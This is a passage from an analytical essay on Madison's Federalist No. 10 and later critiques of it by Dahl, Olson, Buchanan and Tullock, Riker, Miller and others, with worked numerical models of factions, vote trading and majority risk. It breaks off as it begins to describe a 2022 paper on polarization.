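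The better definition, which counts any severe deprivation of a natural right as tyranny, is also hard to apply. Madison's contemporaries did not agree on which rights were natural, and Dahl knew of no Madisonian who had satisfactorily explained how much deprivation counts as severe. He thought they would at least have counted any curtailment of a natural right without one's consent. If property is such a right, every tax that somebody opposed might count as a severe deprivation. Madison's definition of faction has the same problem, because it depends partly on the rights a faction threatens.

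Despite this objection, the theory still has content, because almost everyone now agrees that slavery and religious persecution are tyranny, whatever list of rights they prefer. But the objection weakens the theory on debts and taxes, where each side could claim to be the one wronged.

Dahl also noticed that the Federalist essays show acute fear of majorities but little anxiety about minorities, even though by his definition tyranny by a few is as bad as tyranny by the many. Madison told his readers to be suspicious of the legislature, supposedly the majority's stronghold. Publius showed no deep distrust of the executive, which he expected to be the stronghold of wealth and status. Dahl remarks that this expectation turned out to be wrong.

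### Social checks and rule by minorities

Dahl counted the loss of friends, customers or elections as external checks, along with a president's veto. He thought Madison's admirers had overrated the legal checks and neglected the social ones. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old student notes on his book, quotes him as writing that without certain social prerequisites "no constitutional arrangements can produce a non-tyrannical republic".

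Much of Dahl's case rests on what he called the problem of intensity, which arises when most people mildly favour a law that a minority passionately opposes. He thought neither the Senate nor judicial review protected such minorities, though Americans often credit the Constitution with doing so. Equal representation in the Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly, and less weight to a passionate minority in a large state. According to Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), he also thought judicial review had mostly served the powerful and that most civil rights cases had reduced liberty. The most famous example is Dred Scott in 1857, when the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

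Dahl instead credited agreement on basic values with preventing tyranny. This agreement rules out most alternatives, and politicians fight over the few that remain. When a country splits into two equal camps with strong and opposite convictions, as the United States did over slavery, no constitution will hold it together. Wikisum quotes him calling it "much more plausible" that the Constitution had lasted because American society was democratic than that the society was democratic because of the Constitution.

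This criticism is stronger against Madison's separation of powers than against No. 10, since a multitude of interests is itself a social check. Dahl's aim was also close to Madison's. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a later handbook chapter on the book, describes the moral basis of his approach as the Madisonian principle that nobody should hold unchecked power.

Consensus, however, protects only the people it includes. When Dahl's book appeared, southern states still kept most of their Black citizens from voting, and politically active whites there broadly agreed with this. Dahl's main claim for the American system was that any "active and legitimate" group would probably get an effective hearing at some stage (quoted from the book's conclusion in Richard Krouse's 1982 *Polyarchy & Participation*). He conceded that Black southerners had not been an active group until recently,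 and that other Americans did not regard Communists as legitimate. These exceptions make the claim less comforting, because oppressors usually try to make their victims inactive or illegitimate.

Dahl then described what he thought real democracies were like. He listed eight conditions that a perfect democracy would meet, such as equal votes and equal information for everyone, and called the countries that met them to some minimum degree polyarchies. A polyarchy does not have majority rule in any strong sense, because an election seldom reveals what a majority wants on a particular policy. But elections and constant competition between politicians increase the "size, number, and variety" of the minorities that leaders must take into account. In the passage Krouse quotes, Dahl wrote that a dictatorship is government by a minority and a polyarchy is government by minorities.

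Dahl reasoned that majorities can hardly be tyrants if they seldom rule, so Madison had feared something close to a myth. This inference is too quick, because allied minorities can also outvote other people and take away their land or liberty. Dahl's account rules out a single-minded majority but leaves open how the allies treat everyone else.

### Madison's second thoughts, and Dahl's

Dahl returned to the subject in his article *James Madison* (2005), arguing that Madison had rejected some of his Federalist views after gaining experience of the new government. The later Madison thought the greatest threat came from a minority, and that the majority had to organise a political party to protect itself. He also thought that majorities must be allowed to prevail, and that they would not endanger property if most citizens owned some.

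Events in the 1790s explain much of this change. As Treasury secretary, Hamilton paid the public debt in full to whoever now held it, including speculators who had bought it cheaply, and he founded a national bank. Madison saw a moneyed few governing at the expense of a farming majority that was too scattered to resist. In a newspaper essay of December 1791, "Public Opinion", he wrote that the larger a country is, the harder its real opinion is to discover and the easier it is to counterfeit. Brutus had given a similar warning four years earlier.

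Madison's remedy created a difficulty for his original argument, because a national party helps people in Georgia and New Hampshire learn one another's views and act together, and it works as well for an unjust majority as for a just one. After the 1790s, distance gave much less of the protection Madison had expected, and more depended on the variety of interests. His idea about property also departed from No. 10, where he had given up on removing the causes of faction. If most people own some property, a majority has less reason to attack ownership.

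Dahl thought even the later Madison was wrong in three serious ways. He held that experience since 1787 contradicts Madison's empirical conjecture that size reduces the danger of faction. Madison's conception of basic rights also left out women, African Americans and American Indians, who together made up more than half the adult population. And he actively supported the clause that gave slave states extra representatives for three fifths of their slaves.

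The exclusions matter to Madison's argument about majorities as well as to judgments of his character. If more than half of adults were excluded, even a unanimous vote of the rest came from a minority, so the majority that Madison trusted to defeat minority factions could itself be a minority faction. American experience also gives some support to Dahl's judgment about size, since a large and varied republic kept slavery for more than seventy years after ratification. A defender of Madison could answer that slavery existed under state laws, which his rejected proposal for a national veto might have reached. But Congress itself passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required people in free states to help return those who had escaped. One country's history cannot settle how a republic's size affects tyranny, and comparisons across many countries are a better test.

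### Who gets to compete

Critics of pluralism in the 1960s accepted that there were many groups but asked who belonged to them. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". He counted the entries in an official index of lobbying for 1946 to 1949 and found that 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Surveys also showed that better-off people were far more likely to join organisations. He guessed that about 90 percent of the population could not get into the pressure system.

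Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many people join it. The stronger side in a private quarrel wants to keep it private, while the weaker side wants to draw in onlookers. For that it needs parties and elections, which reach people who belong to no association. On this view, leaving matters to group competition favours the strong, and Madison's majority might fail to outvote a minority faction because most of its members never hear about the fight.

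Theodore Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), doubted that the groups were competing. Congress had taken to passing vague laws and leaving the real decisions to agencies, which worked them out with the best-organised interests in each field. Farm organisations shaped farm policy and had little reason to interfere with anybody else's. Lowi called this interest-group liberalism, and his remedy was for Congress to write clear rules and be answerable for them. If he was right, a country can have thousands of groups that hardly check one another, because each keeps to its own field. Groups that divide up policy this way do not meet even the weaker condition in No. 10, that an unjust aim should fail for lack of support.

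Dahl's answer to such charges rested largely on *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut. He traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and found that few leaders apart from the mayor had influence in more than one area. Wealth, votes, time and expertise were all unevenly distributed, but people short of one often had another. He also argued that most citizens use only a fraction of the influence they could have, so a group that becomes angry enough can usually gain more.

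This is good evidence against one small elite having decided everything in New Haven, but weaker evidence about bias. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that a study of decisions misses the issues that powerful people keep from coming up for decision. Lowi's groups would also pass Dahl's test, since Lowi's complaint was that a different group controlled each field.

Some critics also accused Dahl of passing off rule by elites as democracy. He replied in 1966 that they had mistaken a description for a recommendation. Krouse thinks the critics were substantially right, because Dahl's early books leave fuller democracy out of the realistic choices. Those books suggest that drawing more people into politics might endanger democracy, since poorer citizens seemed to be both less active and more authoritarian. Dahl's later work favours making existing democracies more democratic,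 and Krouse sees this as a sharper break with the early books than Dahl admitted.

### Why losers keep playing

Pluralists had long thought that a country is more stable when its divisions cut across one another, so that opponents over religion may be allies over trade. Social choice theorists, who study how voting rules turn individual preferences into collective decisions, worry about majority cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They regard these cycles as a kind of instability because every outcome can be defeated by another. Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, argued that essentially the same patterns of preference that pluralists praise produce these cycles. He thought this might be good news, since unstable outcomes may help keep the political system stable.

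Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs and is considering two bills, a tariff and a canal. The manufacturers want only the tariff, the westerners want only the canal, and the planters want neither. Voted on separately, each bill loses by two blocs to one. But if the manufacturers and westerners each care more about passing their own bill than about stopping the other's, both would rather pass the two bills than neither, so the package wins. The package can be defeated too, because the planters and manufacturers would both rather drop the canal from it. The planters and westerners can then vote down the tariff, which leaves the legislature with neither bill again.

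Whoever loses a round therefore has a reason to stay and make an offer to one of the winners. Miller thinks this is why losers in such a system keep "playing the game" instead of trying to overturn it. Bernard Grofman and Carole Uhlaner clarify the distinction by separating kinds of stability, and they treat Miller's claim as a link between unstable preferences and a general willingness to accept the rules.

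Madison's three-person illustration also leaves out bargains like the alliance of manufacturers and westerners. The planters can hope to break up the alliance next year, but meanwhile they pay for a canal and a tariff they never wanted. Miller's argument explains why the losers would stay loyal, but it doesn't show that their losses in any one round would be limited.

In a later paper, Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, worked out part of the argument exactly. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of voters on the majority side of two issues, and let *r* measure how far the same people make up both majorities, with zero meaning that the divisions are independent. The voters who win on both issues are then *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* of the total. If a voter's satisfaction is the fraction of issues won, the average satisfaction is (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2, and *r* makes no difference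 to it. Inequality, measured as the average distance from that mean, is

2(*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*)(1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2),

which rises with *r*. Cross-cutting divisions therefore do not create more winning. They spread it around.

If 100 voters split 60 to 40 on each of two issues and the divisions coincide, 60 people win twice, 40 lose twice, and the inequality is 0.48. If the divisions are independent, 36 win twice, 48 win once and 16 lose twice, which lowers the inequality to 0.29. With five independent issues, about one voter in a hundred loses on all of them, whereas if the divisions coincide, the same 40 people lose on every issue, however many there are.

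Cycles need more than this. In the independent case, the package that favours both minorities passes only if more than 34 of the 48 voters who win one issue and lose the other care more about the one they lose. Such an alliance fails if these mixed voters are as likely to care more about the issue they win as the one they lose, or if half the voters already win on both issues. Miller thinks that adding issues makes it more likely that some combination of them will meet these conditions.

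Miller also accepted some corrections. Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman had pointed out that preventing permanent winners is different from preventing permanent losers. Miller added that an equal distribution of satisfaction may not make a country stable if everyone is equally dissatisfied. Tse-min Lin had shown that minorities can sometimes form alliances more easily when divisions are less cross-cutting. Miller traced this to cases where those who lose on one issue are especially likely to win on the other, which is even better for losers than if the two issues were independent.

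On this reading, three groups can be enough if none has a majority and any two can combine. With two solid blocs, the larger wins every vote. Beyond three, the number of groups matters less than the number of issues on which people divide differently. If ten thousand associations sort themselves into two parties, the same citizens still lose every vote. The issues also have to be roughly comparable in importance. If everybody cares most about the same question, the majority on it has no reason to trade it away, and the minority loses on it permanently.

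Miller's argument also depends on losers being able to vote again and have their votes count. Mississippi's 1890 constitution introduced a poll tax and a literacy test that shut out nearly all Black voters, although Black residents were a majority of the state's population. Most Black Mississippians remained unable to vote until the federal Voting Rights Act of 1965. In Miller's model, each voter counts equally and always votes again, so it cannot explain how a disenfranchised group could be kept loyal, or why anyone should want it to be.

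The winter of 1860 shows how much depends on what the losers expect. Abraham Lincoln had won the presidency with about 40 percent of the popular vote, and his party would not have controlled the Senate if the southern members had stayed. On Miller's account, the southerners had good reason to stay and bargain. But seven slave states seceded before Lincoln took office, because their leaders cared about slavery above everything else and expected to keep losing.

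## Public-choice readings of the argument

Miller showed how vote trading can keep losers loyal, but someone still has to pay for the canal and the tariff. Economists had taken up that problem two decades earlier in public choice, the study of politics with the tools of economics. They treat voters, groups and officials as pursuing their own aims in politics, much as people do in markets. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the field's best-known early work, the economist James Buchanan and the lawyer Gordon Tullock asked which voting rules people would accept if they did not yet know which side of later votes they would be on. They assumed only that people want different things from government, not that everyone is selfish. They added that replacing "individual" with "group" throughout would not change the results much, so their conclusions also apply to factions.

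### Two costs of deciding together

A collective decision can burden a citizen in two ways. Other people may decide against the citizen's wishes, for example by levying a tax for a road the citizen never uses. Buchanan and Tullock call this an external cost. Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, which they call decision-making costs.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* relates external costs and decision-making costs to the number of people who must agree before the government acts. If any one person could order repairs at public expense, everybody would order them for their own street, and external costs would be very high. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they disappear under unanimity because nobody consents to being harmed. Decision-making costs rise as more people must agree, and they rise steeply near unanimity because each person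 can hold out for the whole gain when everyone's agreement is needed. Under a looser rule, the others can replace a member who asks too much.

The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. Let *k* be the share of citizens who must agree, and suppose, for illustration, that the expected external cost is 100(1 − *k*)² and the decision-making cost is 50*k*². The sum is smallest when *k* is two thirds, where it is about 33, compared with 37.5 under simple majority and 50 under unanimity. If the expected external cost doubles for some kind of decision, the best *k* rises to 0.8. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected people to want something close to unanimity for laws that alter property rights and looser rules for services such as schools and police, and they saw no reason to treat 51 percent as special.

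Madison kept majority rule and tried to reduce the harm by enlarging the republic. If size halved the external cost in this example, the best rule would be a simple majority and the total cost would fall to 25. But agreement is also harder to reach in a larger republic. In their chapter on decision costs, Buchanan and Tullock compare a country of 100 voters, where a majority is 51, with one of 1,000, where it is 501. They suggest that the harm a citizen should expect may be about the same in both. If size doubles the decision-making cost and leaves the harm unchanged, the total rises to 50. If it also halves the harm, the total is 33, the same as before the republic was enlarged.

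The disagreement with Madison depends on whether size reduces the harm from collective decisions. Buchanan and Tullock doubt that it does, but they don't examine Madison's reasons for believing it. They conclude that governments should be as small as the side effects of each activity allow. They also expected a population with sharp differences to face higher external and decision-making costs, and advised leaving more to private hands in India, Switzerland or the United States than in Sweden. Madison thought such variety protected people. Buchanan and Tullock also argue that people can leave a bad small government, which limits the harm to the cost of moving. That would have helped a Rhode Island creditor more than an enslaved Virginian, who was not free to move.

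### What the book says about Madison

*The Calculus of Consent* discusses Madison in only a few paragraphs. In the chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, Buchanan and Tullock say that interpreting his doctrine is not their purpose, and they leave readers to compare their theory with the one behind the American Constitution. They credit him with seeing that people use government to further their own interests, and they cite his examples of debts, commerce and taxes. They think this partly explains why he wanted to limit both majorities and minorities.

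Buchanan and Tullock also rejected two other readings of Madison. They thought Dahl had turned Madison's theory into one about people seeking power over each other, in which one person's gain is another's loss, whereas they saw politics as a kind of exchange from which everyone might gain. Beard had explained political interests by economic class. They replied that textile unions and textile firms often lobbied together against Japanese imports, while labour as a whole seldom campaigned together.

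Buchanan later claimed a closer kinship with Madison. He wrote that the roots of public choice lay "implicitly in the writings of the American Founders", above all in Madison's essays (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He also placed the book "within the Madisonian vision of the American experience" (quoted in Niclas Berggren, *The Independent Review*, 2014). Their views of motives are indeed similar, but their remedies differ, since Madison relied on the size of the republic and Buchanan on the voting rule.

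The theory also has a limit that bears on Madison's problem, since people will agree on fair rules only if they cannot predict who will usually win. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, in which one side already has the advantage. Yet they suggest that their simplest model suits a country like the America of 1787. They picture that country as made up of small landowners, but nearly a fifth of its people were slaves.

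### Twenty roads and a hundred farmers

The book's strongest challenge to Madison comes from a model that Tullock first published in 1959. In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting*, 100 farmers live along local roads, with four or five farmers on each. The township taxes everyone to pay for repairs, and the farmers vote on each road separately. Buchanan and Tullock give no prices, so suppose there are 20 roads with five farmers each, and a repair costs $1,000 and is worth $150 to each farmer on the road. The repair is worth $750 in all, less than it costs.

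If every farmer votes on the merits, each proposal loses by 95 votes to 5, because 95 farmers would pay $10 each for nothing. But the farmers on eleven roads can agree to vote for one another's repairs. Together they have 55 votes, and all eleven proposals pass. Each of the 55 pays $110 in tax and gets a repair worth $150, for a gain of $40. The other 45 pay $110 each and get nothing, so the township as a whole loses $2,750.

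Members profit from the trade whenever a repair is worth more than $110 to each of them, or $550 in all. A majority of this size will therefore approve projects worth little more than half their cost, because people outside the deal pay 45 percent of the bill.

Buchanan and Tullock expected the eleven roads to split up, because the 45 losers can offer better terms to farmers on two of the winning roads, and those farmers can then be tempted away in turn. They thought the likely result was a chain of overlapping bargains, in which each road trades with enough others to pass its own repair, but different roads have different partners. If the 20 roads are arranged in a circle and each trades votes with the five on either side, every repair gets 55 votes and all 20 pass. Each farmer pays $200 for a repair worth $150 and loses $50.

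Each farmer supports eleven repairs at a cost of $110 and is right to consider that a good bargain. The loss comes from the nine other repairs, which passed despite the farmer's objection. Refusing to trade would be worse, because if the others found replacement votes, the farmers who refused would pay $190 and get no repair to their own road.

This is a serious objection to No. 10. Madison's first mechanism depends on few people sharing any one unjust aim. Here only five farmers want each project, yet a majority forms because its members agree to support one another's aims. More factions can even make this easier. With three factions, each has only two possible partners, but farmers on one road who need the support of ten of the 19 other roads can choose from 92,378 combinations. Madison also expected people with a dishonourable purpose to distrust each other, but Buchanan and Tullock observe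 that Americans attach no real stigma to vote trading, which they call logrolling.

The Constitution contains an example of a majority formed by trading votes. In August 1787 delegates from the Deep South wanted to keep importing slaves, and New England delegates wanted Congress to be able to regulate shipping by a simple majority. The New England delegates voted to bar Congress from ending the slave trade before 1808, and southern delegates let the demand for a two-thirds vote on shipping laws drop. Madison had spoken against the extension to 1808, and recorded in his notes that the two regions had reached an understanding. The regions had no common passion or interest, and the enslaved people harmed by the bargain had no vote. Madison published No. 10 three months later and did not mention this way of forming a majority.

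The economists Douglas Irwin and Randall Kroszner (1996) studied Senate votes on individual duties in the Smoot–Hawley Tariff of 1930 and found signs of vote trading among senators whose states produced unrelated goods. Each duty helped a few producers, while almost everybody paid for all of them.

The objection has limits, because losing $50 on roads is a waste but few people would call it tyranny. The chain of bargains also spreads the waste evenly, which fits Miller's point that shifting majorities keep the same people from always losing. The farmers left out of a fixed alliance of eleven roads have a stronger complaint, and the people left out of the bargain of 1787 had a far stronger one.

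Vote trading can also ease the problem of intensity that troubled Dahl, because a passionate minority can win enough support to stop a measure it opposes by offering its votes on other matters. Buchanan and Tullock thought a proposal to deny southern Democrats free radio time, for example, might pass in a national referendum but would never get through Congress, where southern members could make such trades. But this protection depends on having votes to offer. In 1962 southern Democrats were using the same kind of leverage against civil rights bills, while most Black southerners had no representatives who would bargain for them.

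### Why small groups organise

In No. 10 Madison dismissed the danger of minority factions in a sentence, because he thought the majority would vote them down. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped.

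If a group stands to gain *V* in total and one member's share of the gain is *F*, that member will pay the whole cost *C* of achieving it whenever *FV* is greater than *C*. Suppose a country has a million households and 50 sugar growers. A duty on foreign sugar costs each household $10 a year, or $10 million in all, and brings the growers $6 million, or $120,000 each. A campaign for or against the duty costs $100,000. Any one grower would profit from paying for the whole campaign. The households have more at stake in total, but no household will spend $100,000 to save $10, and a $1 contribution would make no noticeable difference.

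The growers' opponents may not learn about the duty, since saving $10 is hardly worth an evening's reading. Anthony Downs, another economist, had made this point about voters in 1957. Madison's majority still has the legal power to defeat the faction but doesn't use it.

Olson thought most large organisations survived by giving members something that outsiders could not get. American farm bureaus offered cheap insurance and other services, and medical associations offered journals and help with malpractice suits. Many unions could also require workers to pay dues. These organisations lobbied with money that people had paid for other reasons. Truman had expected unorganised people to organise if others harmed them badly enough, but on Olson's account even a serious shared grievance is not sufficient.

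Some large groups do much better than Olson predicted. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's buses for over a year in 1955 and 1956, though each could have ridden to work and left the protest to the others. Churches organised car pools and kept up people's commitment, which partly fits Olson's view that social pressure works in small groups and in federations of them. But conviction mattered too, and his theory barely accounts for it. The theory works best for small losses that few people notice, such as a higher price for sugar.

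Olson's argument also supports Madison in one respect. A mass of debtors who want an unjust law is as hard to organise as a mass of citizens who want to resist one, so large unjust majorities should be rare. This difficulty depends on numbers rather than distance, so faster mail does not remove it. But Madison was wrong to think minority factions harmless, because they organise most easily and the majority he relied on to defeat them is one of the groups least likely to act.

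### Groups broad enough to feel the damage

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson asked how much harm an organised group will do to everyone else. A group that includes a small part of society bears only a small part of the losses it causes. He called a group encompassing if its members make up so much of society that they bear a large part of the losses it causes.

Suppose a group can win $1 million for its members through a rule that shrinks the national income by $20 million, for example by blocking a new machine. If its members receive 1 percent of the national income, their share of the loss is $200,000, so they still gain. If they receive a third, their share is about $6.7 million, so they have no reason to block the machine. In general, a group with a share *s* of the national income gains from a demand as long as the total loss is less than 1/*s* times what it wins. That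 limit is 100 times for the group with 1 percent and three times for the group with a third.

If a hundred narrow groups each impose such a rule, the country loses $2 billion. Each group bears $20 million of that loss, and what the groups win from one another cancels out on average. This is the same trap as the chain of bargains over roads. Three groups, each with a third of the income, would have avoided it because none would have wanted any of the rules. So a few broad groups may do less damage than many narrow ones, even if they never check each other.

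Olson compared Britain, which had many separate unions, with Sweden and Norway, where large federations covered most organised workers and had more reason to care about the whole economy. He also thought that narrow organisations accumulate in stable countries, and that West Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945 partly because dictatorship and military occupation had destroyed theirs. Their growth is weak evidence for this, since countries that are rebuilding and adopting foreign technology often grow fast anyway.

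Work by the economists Lars Calmfors and John Driffill (1988) complicates Olson's pattern. They compared wage bargaining in rich countries and found the best results where it was either very centralised or very decentralised, and the worst in between. A union in a single firm can do little harm, because the firm loses customers if its costs rise, while a national federation bears much of the harm it does. A union covering a whole industry is strong enough to cause damage, and because it covers only that industry, most of the damage falls on others. Later studies have reproduced the pattern only some of the time, but the reasoning suggests that the harm need not fall steadily as groups become fewer and larger.

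Olson's argument holds only if a group bears losses in proportion to its power. A faction with great power but little stake in other people's incomes is not encompassing in his sense. Olson measured harm by lost output, whereas Madison worried about rights, and a majority can violate rights with little loss of output. A majority with 90 percent of the national income could take $1 million in land from the rest and still gain as long as the total loss of output stayed below about $1.1 million. It would easily stay below that if the new owners farmed as well as the old ones. Olson also conceded that a society with a few encompassing organisations might hear fewer opinions and be slower to notice its mistakes.

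### Riker's shrinking majorities

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that a winning coalition shrinks toward the smallest size that can still win, a claim known as the size principle. A coalition that would no longer win if any member left is a minimal winning coalition.

Suppose that 100 farmers each pay $10 into a fund of $1,000, and that whoever controls the majority divides it. If 51 farmers share the money, each receives $19.61 and profits by $9.61. If 80 share it, each profits by only $2.50. If all 100 share it, nobody gains. A coalition of 80 could therefore drop 29 members and make the rest better off.

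Riker's size principle holds only when the winners' gains equal the losers' losses, members can divide the gains as they like, and everyone knows how many votes each side has. Riker expected leaders with poor information to keep some spare votes. He thought history showed that oversized coalitions break up, as the allies who defeated Napoleon did when they quarrelled over the peace settlement. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against their allies Russia and Prussia.

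This partly supports Madison, because the excluded side keeps almost half the votes and needs only a few defectors to win next time, so no faction should grow into a huge and permanent majority. But the winners have a reason to leave out as many people as they safely can. In the chapter *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, Buchanan and Tullock show the smallest case, in which three road projects compete for a grant, and the backers of any two can split it equally and leave the third nothing.

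When legislatures hand out local projects, however, they often pass bills with something for nearly every district. The political scientist Barry Weingast explained this in 1979 by noting that a legislator does not know in advance who will be in the winning coalition. If the road repairs were worth $250 to each farmer instead of $150, repairing all 20 roads would gain everyone $50. A farmer with a 55 percent chance of belonging to a coalition of eleven roads could expect to gain only $27.50, so sharing with everyone would be better. If repairs are worth $150, the same reasoning favours repairing none of the roads, and a habit of sharing with everyone would be wasteful.

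### Replies on Madison's behalf

One reply is that the Constitution requires more than a single majority in a single assembly. Buchanan and Tullock worked out how much this helps in the chapter *The Bicameral Legislature*. In a legislature with one house, vote traders need barely more than half the voters in barely more than half the districts, or about a quarter of all voters. If 39,601 voters are arranged in a square of 199 rows and 199 columns, with each row electing a member of one house and each column a member of the other, vote traders need 10,000 voters when there is only one house and an average of about 17,500, or seven sixteenths of the voters, when there are two.

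In principle, the same 10,000 voters could control both houses if they stood in 100 rows and 100 columns. Buchanan and Tullock thought such a coalition would collapse because each member would be nearly irreplaceable. Dropping one would mean giving up that person's whole row or column, so each member could demand a great deal in return for staying. Organisers would instead seek votes from whoever asked for the least. They would end up with about a quarter of the voters for each house, and about a sixteenth of all voters would count in both. A single house would give the same protection only if seven eighths of its legislators had to agree.

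The constituencies of real chambers overlap more than this. A United States senator's state contains many House districts, so a coalition in the right states can often win both chambers, and the authors thought American farmers already had such a coalition. They regarded the president's veto as a third house with the whole country as its district, which should raise the number of voters a deal must satisfy. Brown and Garlick (2023) cite the political scientist Arend Lijphart's view that a second chamber changes outcomes only if the two chambers are equal in power and different in composition, and they call Congress almost an ideal case of this. Madison also wanted different constituencies to make collusion harder.

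The statistical evidence is mixed, according to Berggren's survey in The Independent Review. Stronger second chambers were associated with smaller governments among American states and in one comparison across countries. Another study found that governments were larger where more officials had a veto, possibly because each official asked for something in return for agreeing. The size of a government's budget is also a poor measure of whether it oppresses anyone.

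A stricter voting rule works more directly. If the township required 80 votes, a bargain would have to cover 16 roads, and each member would pay $160 for a repair worth $150, so the trade would no longer be worth making. A two-thirds rule would not be strict enough, since a bargain covering 14 roads would cost each member only $140. But Madison would probably have rejected this defence for ordinary laws. In Federalist No. 58, he wrote that if passing laws required more than a majority, "the power would be transferred to the minority". A stricter rule can also protect an existing injustice, since a determined minority can block its repeal.

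Downs made a related objection in 1961, in an article defending majority voting against Tullock. He thought the waste came from voting on one road at a time, whereas real voters choose between parties with whole programmes. A party that had repaired all 20 roads would lose to one that promised to repair none, because every farmer would save $50. This is a good answer to the chain of bargains but not to the smaller coalition. A party that promised to repair eleven roads would beat either by 55 votes to 45, and the farmers on the other nine roads would help pay for repairs to roads that weren't theirs.

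The reply closest to Madison's own argument is that large numbers of people find it hard to trade votes. Farmers in Georgia and fishermen in New Hampshire could not easily have traded votes in 1787, and a secret ballot stops traders from checking whether anyone kept a promise. These obstacles offer real protection in referendums but less in a legislature, where a few hundred people vote openly on one bill after another and can punish a broken promise the following week. Hamilton had already objected that a national assembly would meet in one room.

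Buchanan and Tullock suggest another remedy, charging the people who benefit. If the five farmers on a road had to pay the $1,000 themselves, each would pay $200 for a repair worth $150 and would decide against it, whatever the voting rule. Laws that treat everyone alike would also leave the traders less to bargain over, which resembles Carey's condition that the government should hand out few favours. Charging users works for roads because the township can tell who they are, but it does not help when a bargain takes away the rights of people who have no vote, as the bargain of August 1787 did.

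## What the number of factions does in simple models

Madison argued that a larger republic makes unjust majorities rarer and harder to assemble. Both mechanisms concern people who share an aim, whereas vote trading lets a majority form without one. Madison's mechanisms can be modeled with arithmetic. The probabilities in these examples are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, so the direction of a result matters more than its exact size.

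### How often most blocs want the same unjust law

Suppose a country consists of three equal blocs, and each favours an unjust law with probability 0.3, whatever the others think. All three favour it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. There are three ways for exactly two to favour it, each with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, which adds 0.189. A majority therefore wants the law with probability 0.216.

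If each of *n* blocs independently favours the law with probability *p*, the risk that a majority of blocs favours it is the sum of *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every *k* greater than half of *n*, where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* blocs out of *n*. With *p* at 0.3, the risk falls to 0.10 for nine blocs and 0.02 for 25, so Madison's first mechanism works in this model, and its effect grows quite quickly with the number of blocs.

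If *p* is 0.6, the risk rises instead, from 0.65 with three blocs to 0.73 with nine and 0.85 with 25. With more blocs, the share that favours the law tends to be closer to *p*, so the majority's decision depends less on chance and more on whether a typical bloc favours the law. Adding blocs lowers the risk only when fewer than half are likely to have unjust motives, and the risk falls slowly when that share is close to half. At 0.45, it falls only from 0.43 with three blocs to 0.31 with 25. Nearly every group with a vote in South Carolina in 1787 accepted slavery, so splitting those voters into more groups would not have produced a majority against it.

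The French mathematician Condorcet had published the same mathematics in 1785, two years before No. 10, to show when a jury or an assembly would decide correctly. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it, assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As voters are added, the majority's chance of being right rises and approaches certainty. Replacing "right" with "just" gives Madison's first mechanism.

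The calculation considers only one proposed law, but more factions may also bring more unjust projects. Suppose each bloc has one unjust project, which it always supports and every other bloc supports with probability 0.3. With three blocs, a project needs one more supporter and gets one 51 percent of the time, so the country should expect about 1.5 unjust laws. With nine blocs, each project passes only 19 percent of the time, but there are nine projects, so the expected number is 1.7. With 25 blocs it falls to 0.8. On these assumptions, having several factions instead of a few gives no added protection, but having many does.

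### When blocs move together

Condorcet's theorem requires voters' judgments to be statistically independent, which a secret ballot does not ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another may still share evidence, ways of thinking and circumstances, and that these common causes make them err together. The shortage of coin in the 1780s was one such cause, since it pushed debtors in several states towards paper money at about the same time.

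Suppose that one time in five a shared influence moves all the blocs together, so that the country acts as a single bloc and favours the unjust law with probability 0.3. This contributes 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, to the risk, however many blocs there are. With 25 blocs the total risk is about 0.07, and adding a thousand more would hardly lower it.

A shared influence may also make every bloc more likely to favour an unjust law. Suppose each bloc favours the law with probability 0.3 in four years out of five and 0.6 in the fifth, perhaps because of a depression, and the blocs decide independently within each year. As the number of blocs grows, the average risk that the law passes falls towards 0.2, because it almost never passes in an ordinary year and almost always passes in a bad one.

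| Chance that most blocs favour the law | 3 blocs | 9 blocs | 25 blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each favours it with probability 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Each favours it with probability 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Probability 0.3, but all move together one time in five | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Probability 0.3 in four years, 0.6 in the fifth | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The depression example illustrates what the encyclopedia calls the tension between independence and competence. If one describes the circumstances in enough detail to make people's judgments independent, some of those circumstances will mislead most people into being more likely wrong than right. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups become infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better. The same seems true of Madison's republic. Hume remarked that distance keeps a popular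 passion from spreading, and distance also makes shared influences rarer. Anything that carries news and feeling across a country quickly makes those influences more common.

### Spreading opinion over more issues

National politics can itself be a shared influence. In *How Democracies Polarize*, Huang, Siegenfeld and Gelman (2022) applied No. 10 to this problem with a short geometric argument. They treat each voter's opinions as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and they place every voter at the same distance *r* from the centre, so that all are equally extreme overall.

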